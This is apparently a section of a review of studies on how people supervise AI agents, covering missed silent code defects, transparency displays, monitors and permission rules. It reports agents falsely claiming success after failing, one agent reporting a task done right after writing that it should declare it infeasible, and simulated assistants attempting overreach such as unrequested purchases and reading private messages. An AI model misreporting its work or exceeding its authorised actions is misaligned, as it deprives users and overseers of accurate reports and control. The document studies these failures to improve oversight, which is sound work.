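Ratings of thoroughness were more informative, averaging 4.1 when participants fixed the defect and 3.5 when they didn't. Of the sixteen people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other, ten said they had been more thorough on the one they fixed. But participants gave these ratings after finishing the task, and finding a bug may have made them feel thorough. They also spent about 11 minutes on the tasks where they fixed a defect and 6 on the others, though part of that gap must be the time spent on the repair.

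Participants with more programming skill fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the overall trend was statistically significant. People who often delegated long tasks to AI agents were not detectably more or less likely to fix a defect, though with 36 participants the study could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

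These results don't show whether Ana should watch her agent or check its work afterwards. Tang and colleagues studied traps on websites, and Dissanayake and colleagues studied errors in code. Nobody in either experiment tried both methods on the same errors. The better time to check probably depends on the error. Ana has to catch an unwanted payment before it happens, but a programmer can find the missing refund more easily by running the finished code.

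### Does a visible failure make people more careful?

Several interviewees said that an obvious mistake made them start checking again. One said that a citation to a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it". Dissanayake and colleagues used the order of their tasks to test how long this renewed checking lasts.

Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The researchers suggest that failures make people more alert and that a single success may undo this.

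The second figure is uncertain because it comes from only six people. If the 11 cases were independent, the result would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.2% to 41%. The published figures are also inconsistent. Participants fixed 40% of the 35 silent defects that came after a visible failure, which is 14, but the fixes in the two groups add up to 13. If the missing fix belongs in the smaller group, that group's rate doubles to 18%.

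The 9% fix rate is also lower than fading alertness would predict. Participants fixed 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure, so if the failure had made them alert and the effect had then worn off, the rate should have returned to about 39%. Perhaps a correctly completed task after a failure makes people think the problem is over. Chance and the difficulty of the particular tasks are each at least as likely to explain the result, although the difference remained significant when the researchers adjusted for task difficulty.

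Learning about their own mistakes may have helped participants more. After three tasks, they saw how their solutions had done. They fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first half of the session and 51% in the second half. They made extra checks about as often as before, but more of these checks targeted the task's requirements. They also recognised the defect more often when the evidence was in front of them. One participant, who had thought all three solutions were good, said that learning one had failed "made me think there might be a trap".

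Practice may explain part of this improvement, since everyone did the two halves in the same order. Participants also received a report on errors they had missed, which users rarely get. If Ana's agent fails to apply a family discount, the museum is unlikely to tell her.

### Do experienced users supervise better?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how supervision changes with experience, using data on interactive use of Claude Code by people who had signed up since 19 September 2025. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. But more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is the time from when the agent starts working until it stops, usually about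 45 seconds.

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each action in advance and so rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more sceptical, because both rates are low and even experienced users leave the agent alone more than 90% of the time.

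Neither interpretation follows from the interruption rate, which has the same weakness as the approval rate for permission prompts. Suppose a new user's agent goes wrong in 5% of turns and the user interrupts it every time. An experienced user sets harder tasks, so the agent goes wrong in 18% of turns, and the user interrupts it in half of those. Their interruption rates are 5% and 9%, as in Anthropic's data, but the experienced user is missing half the errors. Anthropic mentions harder tasks as a possible reason for the increase.

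People also interrupt agents for reasons other than errors. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32%, users supplied missing technical information or corrections, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In other cases, users already had enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves, or had changed their minds about the task.

The people with 750 sessions may always have been different from the rest. To reach 750 within five months of signing up, they had to start about five sessions a day. Claude Code also asked for approval by default at the time, so some newcomers may have seemed cautious only because they had not yet changed the settings. Anthropic changed that default in August, so the same comparison today would partly reflect the new default.

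A second report, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), separates experience with the agent from knowledge of the task. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Claude read each session and rated how much the user seemed to know about the task, so an accountant who had never programmed could count as an expert on a script for reconciling accounts. Each instruction from a novice led to about five actions by the agent, and each instruction from an expert led to about 12. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 4% of novices' and 15% of experts' ended in what Anthropic calls verified success. This last comparison adjusts for the type of work, its estimated value and several other factors.

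This fits the Python experiment, in which knowing the language helped but frequent agent use did not. However, the two measures in Anthropic's report are partly circular. Claude rated users as more expert if they corrected it and asked it to verify the right things, so people who supervised well were more likely to count as experts. Passing tests can also count towards verified success, and every silent defect in the Python experiment passed its checks.

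We can't call experienced users complacent without knowing how much they ought to check, and a similar dispute about pilots has the same problem. Experienced users may lose little by giving up approvals, since Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. It is probably a better use of their attention to let the agent run and interrupt when a test fails or the work stalls. But this works only if errors become visible, and neither report shows that experienced users find more of the errors that stay hidden.

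### Does using agents erode the skill to check them?

Mitchell and colleagues' position paper discusses the slower loss that Bainbridge described, and summarises their claim as "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that people who hand their work to agents get less practice at gathering evidence, questioning it and solving problems, and eventually lose the abilities they need to supervise the agent.

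Delegation could make people worse at finding an agent's errors by eroding their skill. This requires that delegation reduces practice, that less practice erodes skill, and that less skill makes people worse at finding errors. The evidence for the last step is fairly direct, since better Python programmers fixed more silent defects. That is a correlation among 36 people, but knowing a programming language very likely helps someone check code written in it.

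Most of the evidence that using AI erodes skill comes from work other than supervising agents. Mitchell and colleagues cite an observational study of doctors who used AI during colonoscopies, and a study of essay writing that found reduced brain connectivity in people using a language model. The colonoscopy study is more relevant because it concerns experts looking for something that is easy to miss, but an observational study can't rule out other changes in the clinic as the cause. In the essay study, reduced connectivity while people used the model doesn't show that they are less able without it.

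Some of the evidence comes from users' reports about themselves. A doctor explained why he stopped using AI to write his notes. Programmers have said that checking an agent's work is tedious and that they feel distant from the code. One person Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said that "my coding skills are getting rusty". These users may well be right, but they can't easily tell lost skill from lost interest or ordinary forgetting. Several of their complaints are about attention, which a person can recover by taking a break.

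Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen. They add that agents are improving too quickly for people to keep up. These are good reasons to expect supervision to be difficult, but they don't show that it harms the supervisor.

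The Python experiment is a weak test of whether using agents erodes people's ability to check them. If it does, frequent users should have missed more defects, but they did not detectably miss more. Erosion could still have occurred, because good programmers may use agents more, which would hide the effect. Participants also got better at finding defects during the session. An hour is too short to lose a skill, but the improvement suggests that supervising can teach people what to look for, at least when someone tells them what they missed.

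Mitchell and colleagues also warn about training. If developers treat users' approvals as a sign of good work, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, models may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim. The paper offers no measurements of this happening. It could happen even if users kept all their skills but stopped reading carefully.

A direct test would randomly assign programmers to delegate most of their coding or to write it themselves for several months. Both groups would then write code without an agent and look for defects planted in an agent's work. If the group that delegated did worse on both tasks, the claim would have strong support. Until someone runs such a study, the claim is a reasonable extrapolation from other fields, and a good enough reason for people in critical jobs to keep practising by hand.

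Many users never learned to read code in the first place. In Anthropic's data on sessions that produced code, people in other occupations reached verified success 29% of the time, close to the 34% for people in software jobs. People outside software can now get working programs without being able to read them. One participant in the Python experiment reported accepting code when they understood what it should produce "but not all of the implementation". Beginners in that experiment missed five out of six silent defects but were about as confident as everyone else.

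## Does showing more of an agent's work help people check it?

Designers have tried to make an agent's errors easier to catch by showing people more of what it does. Researchers use the term transparency for how much an interface shows about what the agent is doing, why, and what it is likely to do next. Most experiments on transparency come from military research and have one person supervise robots or unmanned vehicles.

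### Three levels of transparency

In a 2014 report from the US Army Research Laboratory, *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, Chen, Procci and colleagues sorted the information a supervisor might need into three levels. The last column applies these levels to Ana's museum tickets.

| Level | What the interface shows | What Ana might see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The agent's current state, goals and proposed actions | "Selecting the ten o'clock slot" |
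| 2 | Its reasoning and the constraints it considers | "You asked for Saturday morning, under 60 euros" |
| 3 | What it projects will happen, with the chance of success and any uncertainty | "The next click will charge 54 euros to your card" |

The levels follow Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness, in which a person perceives what is there, understands it, and projects what will happen next. A display can skip a level, though, because someone in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its projected outcome.

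Today's agents mostly show the first two levels in their plans and traces. A permission prompt shows the next action but often not its effect.

Chen and colleagues did not expect transparency to always increase trust. If a display shows that an agent is unreliable, people should trust it less. A good display should therefore help people accept correct work and reject faulty work. Experiments have to measure these separately, because a display that leads people to accept everything also makes them accept more correct work.

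### Supervising robots and unmanned vehicles

*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) reviews several experiments built on these levels. In one, people watched a simulated environment for threats while keeping track of a robot that carried supplies for their squad. They predicted the robot's future state better when the display included the robot's projections, such as its arrival time and resource use, than when they saw only its current state and reasons. Their workload did not rise, and adding information about uncertainty brought no further benefit.

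The display had given people some of the answers, so the result is not surprising. But it supports the prediction from aviation that showing the next action helps more than showing the current state.

Extra information can also do harm. In another experiment in the review, an agent called RoboLeader suggested route changes for a convoy. Some people saw only the suggestion, some also saw a reason, such as "Dense fog ahead", and some saw the reason and how old the information was, such as "1 hour". Seeing the reason alone made people less likely to accept bad suggestions and improved their choice of routes. Adding the age undid the benefit, perhaps because people found it hard to interpret, not knowing, for example, whether hour-old fog would still be there. The people who saw no reason and those who saw the age both reported trusting the agent more than those who saw only the reason, even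 though they did worse.

When the researchers repeated the experiment and gave people information about both routes, the reasons did not clearly help. They seemed to make people who described themselves as prone to complacency do worse.

Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) had more encouraging results in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*. Participants directed several unmanned vehicles, and an agent recommended one plan for each mission and offered a second. Its recommendation was wrong in three of the eight missions. As the display went from level 1 to all three levels, performance and trust improved, while workload and response time did not increase. People were best at both accepting correct recommendations and rejecting wrong ones when they saw all three levels. In a replication by Stowers and colleagues, people also performed best with the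 most information, but they took longer to respond.

A larger experiment found an improvement in only one of the two skills. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), 131 students each completed 200 missions, choosing between two vehicles with advice from a program that was right 75% of the time. In every mission they saw how much weight the program gave to each factor, such as fuel use. In half of the missions they also saw its calculations, including the predicted effects of rain and other conditions on each vehicle.

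With the fuller display, students accepted correct advice more often, made correct decisions faster, and reported less workload and more trust. But they did not reject wrong advice any more often. In signal detection terms, they became better at telling correct advice from wrong advice but also more inclined to agree, and the two changes cancelled out when the advice was wrong.

An overall score can improve even when people catch no more of the bad advice. Suppose a program gives good advice on 75 missions and bad advice on 25. With the simple display, people accept 60 of the good recommendations and reject 15 of the bad ones, so they score 75. With the fuller display, they accept 67 and still reject 15, so they score 82. They follow ten bad recommendations either way. The improvement matters most to people who reject too much good advice, but the testers who approved most of the dangerous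 commands in Anthropic's trial had the opposite problem.

The students could have used the fuller display to find the program's mistakes, but they had to compare its graph with the map. If the program overlooked rain on a vehicle's route, for example, the rain symbol appeared on the map but not in the graph.

The researchers also told some students whether the program was "highly" or "somewhat" confident in each recommendation. When it was somewhat confident, students rejected more of its bad advice but also more of its good advice, so their accuracy did not improve overall.

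In a similar vehicle task, *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* gave people either 25 or 12 seconds to decide. A more transparent display improved their accuracy but did not make up for having less time.

### What the combined studies support

Reviewers disagree about how far these results generalise. Rajabiyazdi, in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, combined ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. In an experiment with 24 people, Rajabiyazdi also found no evidence that showing the rationale for a system's output improved how people relied on it. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, however, cites several reviews, including *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency* by Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023), to support the conclusion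 that transparency can make people use automation more accurately without requiring more time or effort.

These conclusions are compatible because some displays can help even if the average display does not. The displays tested range from a three-word reason to a panel of graphs. The task also matters. Army Research Laboratory's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* describes a study in which transparency increased trust only when the robot was collecting or filtering information. An average over such different cases is of little use to a designer.

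A computer-use agent's work is also harder to display than that of these vehicles. In the student experiment, each decision involved two vehicles, three capabilities and at most three relevant conditions. A computer-use agent may take a hundred steps through pages its designers never saw, and a language model writes much of the account of those steps.

### Three displays for one agent

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, published in February 2026, reports three studies of Microsoft's Magentic-UI. Each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

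The first study used the pizza, tuna recipe and aquarium tasks described earlier. Participants had the ordinary trace, which also summarised groups of actions. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems, the final result was wrong for one of nine pizza orders, five of ten recipe lists and ten of twelve aquarium calculations.

In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of the participants noticed, and none of them reached the correct answer. In most of the faulty recipe lists, the agent had not scrolled down to the examples in the appetiser section. To catch that error in the trace, participants had to notice a missing step, because there was no bad action to see.

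Participants found the trace long and repetitive, and several checked it only if the final answer looked odd. One saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website, which "kinda defeats the point", but decided to trust it anyway.

In the second study, the researchers tried three shorter displays. Participants received finished answers and judged whether they were correct. Eight of the participants had also taken part in the first study.

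- The **flowchart** showed the main actions as boxes joined by arrows.
- The **citation** display justified the answer in a short text, with links to screenshots.
- The **specification** listed the requirements that the answer had to meet, with a tick beside each one the agent had met. It also listed the agent's assumptions, for example that a museum member would bring no guests.

The published percentages correspond to the counts below. The researchers also accepted "insufficient information" as a response where it was reasonable.

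| Display | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers accepted | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 | 11 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 12 of 23 | 10 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 15 of 23 | 12 of 12 | 8.7 minutes |

The flowchart may have done worst because it drew attention to the agent's general approach, which was often sensible even when one step had gone wrong. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the process seemed reasonable. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did."

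The ranking is tentative, because each display came with its own questions and the specification may have had easier ones. Only six judgements separate the specification from the flowchart. Participants also took longest with the specification, and went back to the full trace more often than with the other two. On average, they ranked the full trace last by preference but first for how well it would help them check an answer.

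### Faster checking and more confidence

In the third study, the researchers linked the specification to the full trace, so that clicking on a requirement took the user to the relevant text and screenshot. A green tick meant that the agent had met the requirement, a yellow question mark meant that it was unclear whether it had, and a red cross meant that the evidence contradicted the requirement. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary trace. Half the answers in each set were wrong.

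| Measure | Ordinary trace | New display | Hedges' g (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answers judged correctly | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time taken when people caught a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when people accepted a wrong answer, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (about 0 to 1.88) |

Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the individual values. People who caught an error took 41 seconds less on average with the new display, and individual times typically varied by about 62 seconds around the average. Dividing 41 by 62 gives about 0.66, or 0.65 with unrounded figures and a small correction for sample size. Here g is negative because the new display was faster. By convention, researchers call 0.2 a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

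In the published averages, the slight gain in accuracy came from judgements of correct answers. Participants wrongly rejected two correct answers with the ordinary trace and none with the new display. They caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, although with the new one they found errors faster and felt surer of their judgements when they missed one.

These effects are uncertain. The interval for accuracy runs from a medium-sized harm to a large benefit, the interval for time includes zero, and the interval for confidence begins at about zero. The confidence result is based on 11 missed errors with each display. The calculation treats these errors as independent even though some came from the same person, so the true uncertainty is greater than the interval shows.

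Twelve people are enough to show that users miss certain kinds of error and to find out what they were thinking, but too few to establish which display is best. The rise in misplaced confidence is more believable than its interval alone suggests, because the 131 students also became more willing to agree with a program when it was more transparent. People in the Python experiment were also usually confident when they missed silent defects.

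The conditions may also have made the two displays seem more alike than they would be in ordinary use. Participants had a browser, and many redid the task themselves. Several said they would not make that effort in everyday life. There, a display that speeds up checking might persuade more people to check at all.

### Long traces and short summaries

These studies show that a trace detailed enough to reveal an error in one step is too long for most people to read. A summary is short enough, but it can omit the detail that was wrong.

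Suppose Ana's agent takes 60 steps and picks Sunday instead of Saturday at step 23. The trace records the wrong date, but Ana would have to find it among 59 other steps. A summary might read "chose a morning slot and selected four tickets", which is true but leaves out the date, so she has no reason to look further.

A specification partly avoids this by describing what must be true of the result instead of summarizing the steps. Ana can compare the requirement "the date is Saturday" with a single screenshot. But this only works for requirements that someone has thought to list. For example, three participants each wanted a different calculation once they noticed that the aquarium charged different prices on different days.

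The list of assumptions covers some of these gaps. The agent assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, where residents could get a different price. Only two participants in the first study noticed, one because Magentic-UI asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. If the assumption were listed beside the answer, users could still see it when they came back.

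Even a good specification can't easily show that a search was complete. One participant in the final study could check whether particular facts were right, but had to trust that the agent had looked everywhere it should have.

The ticks may also mislead people. The researchers prepared the annotations by hand and deliberately followed the agent's trace even where it was wrong, so the display showed a green tick when the trace falsely reported that the agent had met a requirement. They suggest these ticks may have contributed to the higher confidence.

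### When the agent reports success but has failed

More detail doesn't help if the detail is false. In the one pizza order that went wrong, a participant had added two side dishes. According to the trace, the agent had put three items in the cart. The participant believed this, but the cart had only two.

In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) measured how often an agent's final report is wrong. Their agent, which used the model Qwen3.7-plus, fully solved 290 of 361 tasks on the desktop test OSWorld. In 64 of the 71 failures, it finished by claiming success, and 61 of those claims mentioned no obstacle. In the other seven, the agent ran out of steps six times and a content filter stopped it once. The agent could have declared failure, but it never did in about 9,100 calls to the model.

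The agent's reasoning during the task was more informative than its report. In one failed run, the agent wrote, "At this point, I should declare the task as infeasible," and then reported the task as done. Kumar and colleagues searched the reasoning for 16 kinds of phrase they had chosen in advance, such as "not working" and "going in circles". The failure rates below are calculated from their counts.

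| What the record contained | Number of runs | Share that failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A claim of success | 331 | 19% |
| No claim of success | 30 | 23% |
| A phrase suggesting trouble | 190 | 31% |
| No such phrase | 171 | 7% |

This agent solves 80.3% of these tasks, and its claims of success were true 80.7% of the time, so someone who knew the first figure would learn almost nothing from a claim. They would learn much more from whether the agent used a phrase suggesting trouble. Claims of success were more informative from a weaker model, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, which solved 32% of the tasks, but only 45% of its claims were true.

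Failed runs were also 2.4 times as long as successful ones, which gave the agent more opportunities to write such phrases. Length alone is a useful warning. If you picked one failed run and one successful run at random, the failed one would have produced more text about 80% of the time. The developers who grew suspicious when a run took unusually long had good reason to.

CURA is a monitor that combines several of these signals and can raise an alarm while the agent is still working. With false alarms limited to 10% of successful runs, it detected 42% of the failures, typically 31 steps before the run ended. It was weak at detecting failures that happened quickly and without visible trouble, which a person reading the trace would probably miss too.

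Kumar and colleagues found no evidence that the agent was deliberately deceiving anyone. The reason for a false report matters less to users than its effect, which is to remove the cue that would make them check the agent's work.

### Finding decisions that the agent did not mention

An agent can finish a task without mentioning a choice it made that its user would have wanted to make. For example, it might drop incomplete records from an analysis and so change which people the results describe. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether a second AI system can find such choices and point the user to the evidence.

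The method first cuts the record of a session into pieces of evidence, such as a paragraph from the agent or a command with its result, keeping each piece's original text and location. It then groups the pieces into "behaviours", each linking what the user asked for, what the agent did and what it said afterwards. It groups related behaviours and connects the groups in a graph. Ordinary code does all of this, so no language model can invent an action at this stage. A language model then reads the organised record and lists the decisions the user should check.

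In Ana's case, one behaviour might link her request for four tickets, the agent's click on a six-euro "flexible date" option, and its message "tickets selected". Seeing these together makes it obvious that she never asked for the option and the agent never mentioned it.

Sun and colleagues built a benchmark in three parts, each containing 100 examples from software engineering. In SpecGAP, they removed requirements from a project's documentation, and the monitor had to find behaviour in the code that the remaining text did not specify. In SilentSwap, they changed what the code did in ways that its existing tests did not catch. FeedbackTrace uses real sessions in which a user later objected to something the agent had done. The monitor saw only what came before the objection and had to identify the decision the user would object to.

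Eight language models served as monitors in the test, with both the original material and the organised version. The scores are averages over the eight models, on scales from 0 to 1.

| Test | What the monitor had to do | Original material | Organised evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SpecGAP | Identify the missing requirements | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| SpecGAP | Find the code that showed them | 0.39 | 0.48 |
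| SilentSwap | Find the changed code | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| SilentSwap | Explain what the change did | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| FeedbackTrace | Identify the decision the user objected to | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| FeedbackTrace | Cite at least one correct piece of evidence | 0.51 | 0.56 |

Organising the evidence helped the monitors locate changed code much more than it helped them understand the change. Similarly, some people in the Python experiment produced evidence of a defect but did not recognise it. Two other language models scored the answers that required an explanation or a description of a decision, so those figures also depend on how these models judged the answers.

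Long records were hard for AI monitors too. Three of the models cited a correct piece of evidence in 67% of the FeedbackTrace examples with the shortest third of records, but in 42% of those with the longest third. Organising the evidence raised the figure for the longest third by about 11 percentage points.

Sun and colleagues also added their method to Codex and tried it on five research tasks adapted from documented problems. In one, checks of an online service had passed only because the program reused old responses and never contacted the service. In another, a new method beat the old one after receiving a larger search budget. Codex disclosed the key problem in all five cases with the added review and in none without it. These results show that the method can work, but not how often, because there were only five cases and they were selected.

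None of these tests measured whether people make better decisions with the monitor's findings. A monitor that misses about half the important decisions could make users less careful if they take a short list to mean that everything else is fine. Still, a list of decisions with links to the original record is much less work for a user to review than a full trace, and the user can verify each item without relying on the agent's description.

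### What helps people predict the next action

The best candidate for what to show users is the agent's next action and its effect, such as "the next click will charge 54 euros to your card". Projections improved people's predictions in the squad robot experiment, although nobody seems to have run the same test with a computer-use agent. The harness can show the action accurately because it receives each action from the model before carrying it out. The effect is less certain because it depends on the website. Later steps are even less certain because the agent will choose them only after it has seen the pages in between.

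Showing the agent's assumptions and what information it lacks should also help, because users can see where it may do something they didn't intend. If Ana reads "assumes that both children need paid tickets", she can predict that the agent will buy four tickets, and she can tell it that her daughter gets in free. Participants in the Microsoft studies used listed assumptions to find errors, and one ranked the specification first because it showed what the agent couldn't find. The evidence for explaining the agent's reasoning is more mixed. In the RoboLeader experiments, a short reason helped people who knew little about the routes, but not those who already had more information.

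A sensible-looking process, a row of green ticks and a claim of success mostly just reassure users. Users can recognise such information by asking whether it would look different if the agent had failed. The agent that Kumar and colleagues tested claimed success in 90% of its failures and 92% of its successes, so its final claim would usually have looked the same. In the pizza order, a screenshot of the cart would have looked different because it would have shown two items instead of three.

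## Which divisions of decisions between person and agent prevent unwanted actions?

A better display helps only if the user looks at it at the right moment. Designers can also change which decisions reach the user. Ana's agent could ask before every click, follow a plan she has approved, apply rules she wrote in advance, or have a second AI model review its actions. Any of these arrangements can let through an action she didn't want or block one she wanted, so an experiment has to count both errors and measure the time each arrangement takes.

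### Fewer bad actions or better corrections

*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied 48 people overseeing agents on live websites. It compared four strategies, some of them based on a plan, that differed in how the user and the agent divided the work (delegation structure) and how involved the user stayed while the agent worked (engagement level).

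The researchers looked separately at how often the agent did something problematic and how often users corrected it once it was visible. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies, but users' ability to correct the remaining ones did not improve as much.

Reducing the number of problematic actions is still worthwhile, even if users get no better at correcting them. Suppose an agent does something problematic in 40 of 100 tasks and its user corrects half of these, which leaves 20. If a plan-based strategy cuts the 40 to 20 and the user still corrects half, 10 are left.

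This result is more favourable to plans than that of the errands experiment, in which people rarely recognised a faulty plan. The two results could both hold if a plan helps mainly by guiding the agent, as some co-planning systems try to do, even when the reader misses the plan's faults, but this explanation is untested.

Participants' comments suggest that corrections lagged behind because stepping in depended not only on the controls people had, but also on whether they could tell that a risky moment needed their judgement. A pause button doesn't help Ana much if the page where the agent pays looks like all the pages before it.

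### Approving every action or writing rules first

A user who doesn't want to judge each action could decide in advance what the agent may do. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this approach on 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through the same scripted day of email, an airport trip and tidying up afterwards. The assistant attempted 11 actions that the day's goals required and seven that were overreach, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages.

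One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a language model had reviewed the actions beforehand, let eight run automatically, and sent the other ten to the user. The third group set four standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information. Five actions fit none of these categories and ran automatically.

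| | Approve every action | Model decides when to ask | Standing rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach allowed | 40% | 46% | 60% |
| Required actions blocked | 6% | 3% | 3% by the rules alone |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Time per person | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds, including writing the rules |

With standing rules, "never" rules blocked 11 of the 385 required actions, or 3%. That figure excludes any required actions that people refused when asked.

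People with standing rules let through the most overreach. After Yan corrected for multiple comparisons, the difference from approving every action was statistically reliable, but the difference from the model's review was not. The rules reduced the number of prompts but did not reliably save time, though the few seconds it took to write the rules would matter less over a longer period.

Assignment to the groups was not fully random, because Yan later recruited extra people only for the standing-rules group. Among the participants recruited earlier, the gap was larger, although only 16 of them had written rules.

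### Why the rules protected people so little

Of the 140 rules that people wrote, 114 were "ask" rules, which postpone each decision until the agent is about to act. When the agent asked, people in this group approved 67% of the overreach. Only 15 of the 148 overreach actions they let through ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

Little of the difference arose because people who disliked such actions could choose "never", leaving a more permissive group who chose "ask". When the assistant offered to add travel insurance for $12, 31 of the 35 people had a rule that made it ask, and 19 of them approved. Even if the other four would all have refused, the approval rate would have been 54%, compared with 35% among people who were asked to approve every action.

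The study can't show what caused the difference. Perhaps writing rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. A researcher could test this by having half the participants write rules and then showing everyone the same prompts, whatever the rules said.

Evidence from the group with the model's review suggests that rarity is not the main reason people miss bad requests. Seven of this group's ten prompts concerned overreach, compared with seven of 18 for people asked to approve every action. If rarity were the main reason, the group with the model's review should have approved less of the overreach, but it approved slightly more.

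The reviewing model sorted the actions well. It sent the user all seven overreach actions and three of the 11 required ones. If it had blocked all ten instead of asking, it would have prevented every overreach, but the assistant would have failed to carry out 27% of the required actions.

Not all of the approved overreach was a mistake. Most people in every group let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but many travellers might welcome. Participants were also spending imaginary money. Their answers to questions Yan asked before the day began are better evidence of mistakes. Among the overreach actions that reached people through an "ask" rule, 56 were ones they had earlier said the assistant should never take, and they approved 24 of those.

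### Narrower rules

A firm rule is hard to choose when it covers a broad category of actions. "Never spend money" would block the lounge pass, but also the airport ride the user asked for. This can't be the whole explanation, because only ten of the 35 people chose a "never" rule for private information. Both actions in that category were overreach, so the rule would have blocked them without blocking anything the user wanted. But when people wrote their rules, they could not have known that both actions would be overreach.

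Narrower rules might be easier to commit to. *Options, Not Clicks* describes ConLeash, a program that sits between an agent and its tools. When the agent tries to email a brochure, for example, ConLeash offers the user options that limit which files the agent may attach and who may receive them. It turns the user's choice into a rule, allows later actions that fit the rule, and prompts the user again when the agent tries to go beyond it. Users can also set absolute limits in plain language, such as never sending files from outside the project folder to external recipients.

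On 984 recorded sequences of tool use, ConLeash let 98.3% of harmless actions run and caught 99.4% of actions that went beyond what the user had allowed. In records of real sessions, it caught 278 of 291 such unauthorized actions. In a study, 16 people granted limited standing permissions 3.5 times as often as they granted unlimited ones with an ordinary prompt. So people will use narrower rules if a prompt offers them at the right moment, although this doesn't show that they choose the right limits.

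A rule in everyday language also requires a way to determine which tools it covers. Yan built a classifier for this and simulated a "never" rule for each kind of action. The classifier failed to stop 14% of the tools that belonged to a forbidden category. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced this to 11%, but raised the share of harmless tools that it stopped or sent to the user from 4% to 7%. The experiment with people avoided such errors by fixing every label in advance, so real standing rules might protect users even less.

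### When to check a long task

Agents can also spare the user by asking less often but at better times. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, began by watching eight people deal with agents' mistakes in five tasks each. Most followed a cycle of checking the result, going through the steps from the beginning to find any mistake, correcting the faulty step, and waiting while the agent redid the work from there.

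If Ana checks only at the end, a wrong date at the second step can spoil everything after it. If she checks after every step, she might as well buy the tickets herself. Zhou and colleagues look for the schedule that takes the least time. Suppose the user has verified everything up to step i, and the next check comes after step j. If each kind of work takes the same time at every step, the expected time from step i to the end of the task is

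T(i, j) = c + P(i, j)·V(j) + Σ Q(i, m)·[(m − i)·d + k + (j − m + 1)·r + V(m − 1)]

where the sum runs over every step m from i + 1 to j. The symbols have these meanings:

- c is the time it takes to confirm a result, d to diagnose one step, k to explain a correction, and r for the agent to redo one step.
- P(i, j) is the probability that the agent gets every step from i + 1 to j right.
- Q(i, m) is the probability that its first error is at step m.
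- V(n) is the expected time still needed once the user has verified step n, with the best possible schedule from there. At the end of the task it is zero.

The formula leaves out the agent's first attempt, which takes the same time under any schedule.

Suppose a task has two steps, choosing a time slot and filling in the tickets, and the agent gets each step right 80% of the time. Confirming takes Ana 10 seconds, diagnosing an error takes 5 seconds per step, and explaining a correction takes 15 seconds. The agent takes 20 seconds to redo a step.

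Once Ana has verified the first step, only the second can go wrong, so V(1) = 10 + 0.2 × (5 + 15 + 20 + V(1)), which gives 22.5 seconds. If she checks only at the end, the first error is at step one with probability 0.2 and at step two with probability 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16:

T(0, 2) = 10 + 0.2 × (5 + 15 + 40 + T(0, 2)) + 0.16 × (10 + 15 + 20 + 22.5) = 41 seconds

Checking after each step takes 45 seconds, calculated the same way, so a single check at the end is faster. But early checks save more time when lost work takes longer to redo. If the agent needs 60 seconds to redo a step, checking after each step takes 65 seconds and checking at the end takes 71.

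### Testing the schedule

Zhou and colleagues tested their schedule on 48 people who supervised simulated agents in three tasks of 8 to 16 steps, which were filling a shopping cart, editing images and playing a cooking game. Each person did every task twice, once with the model's checks and once with a check only at the end. The agent made an error at the same point both times. The extra checks reduced the average time by 13.5%, from 265 to 229 seconds, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them.

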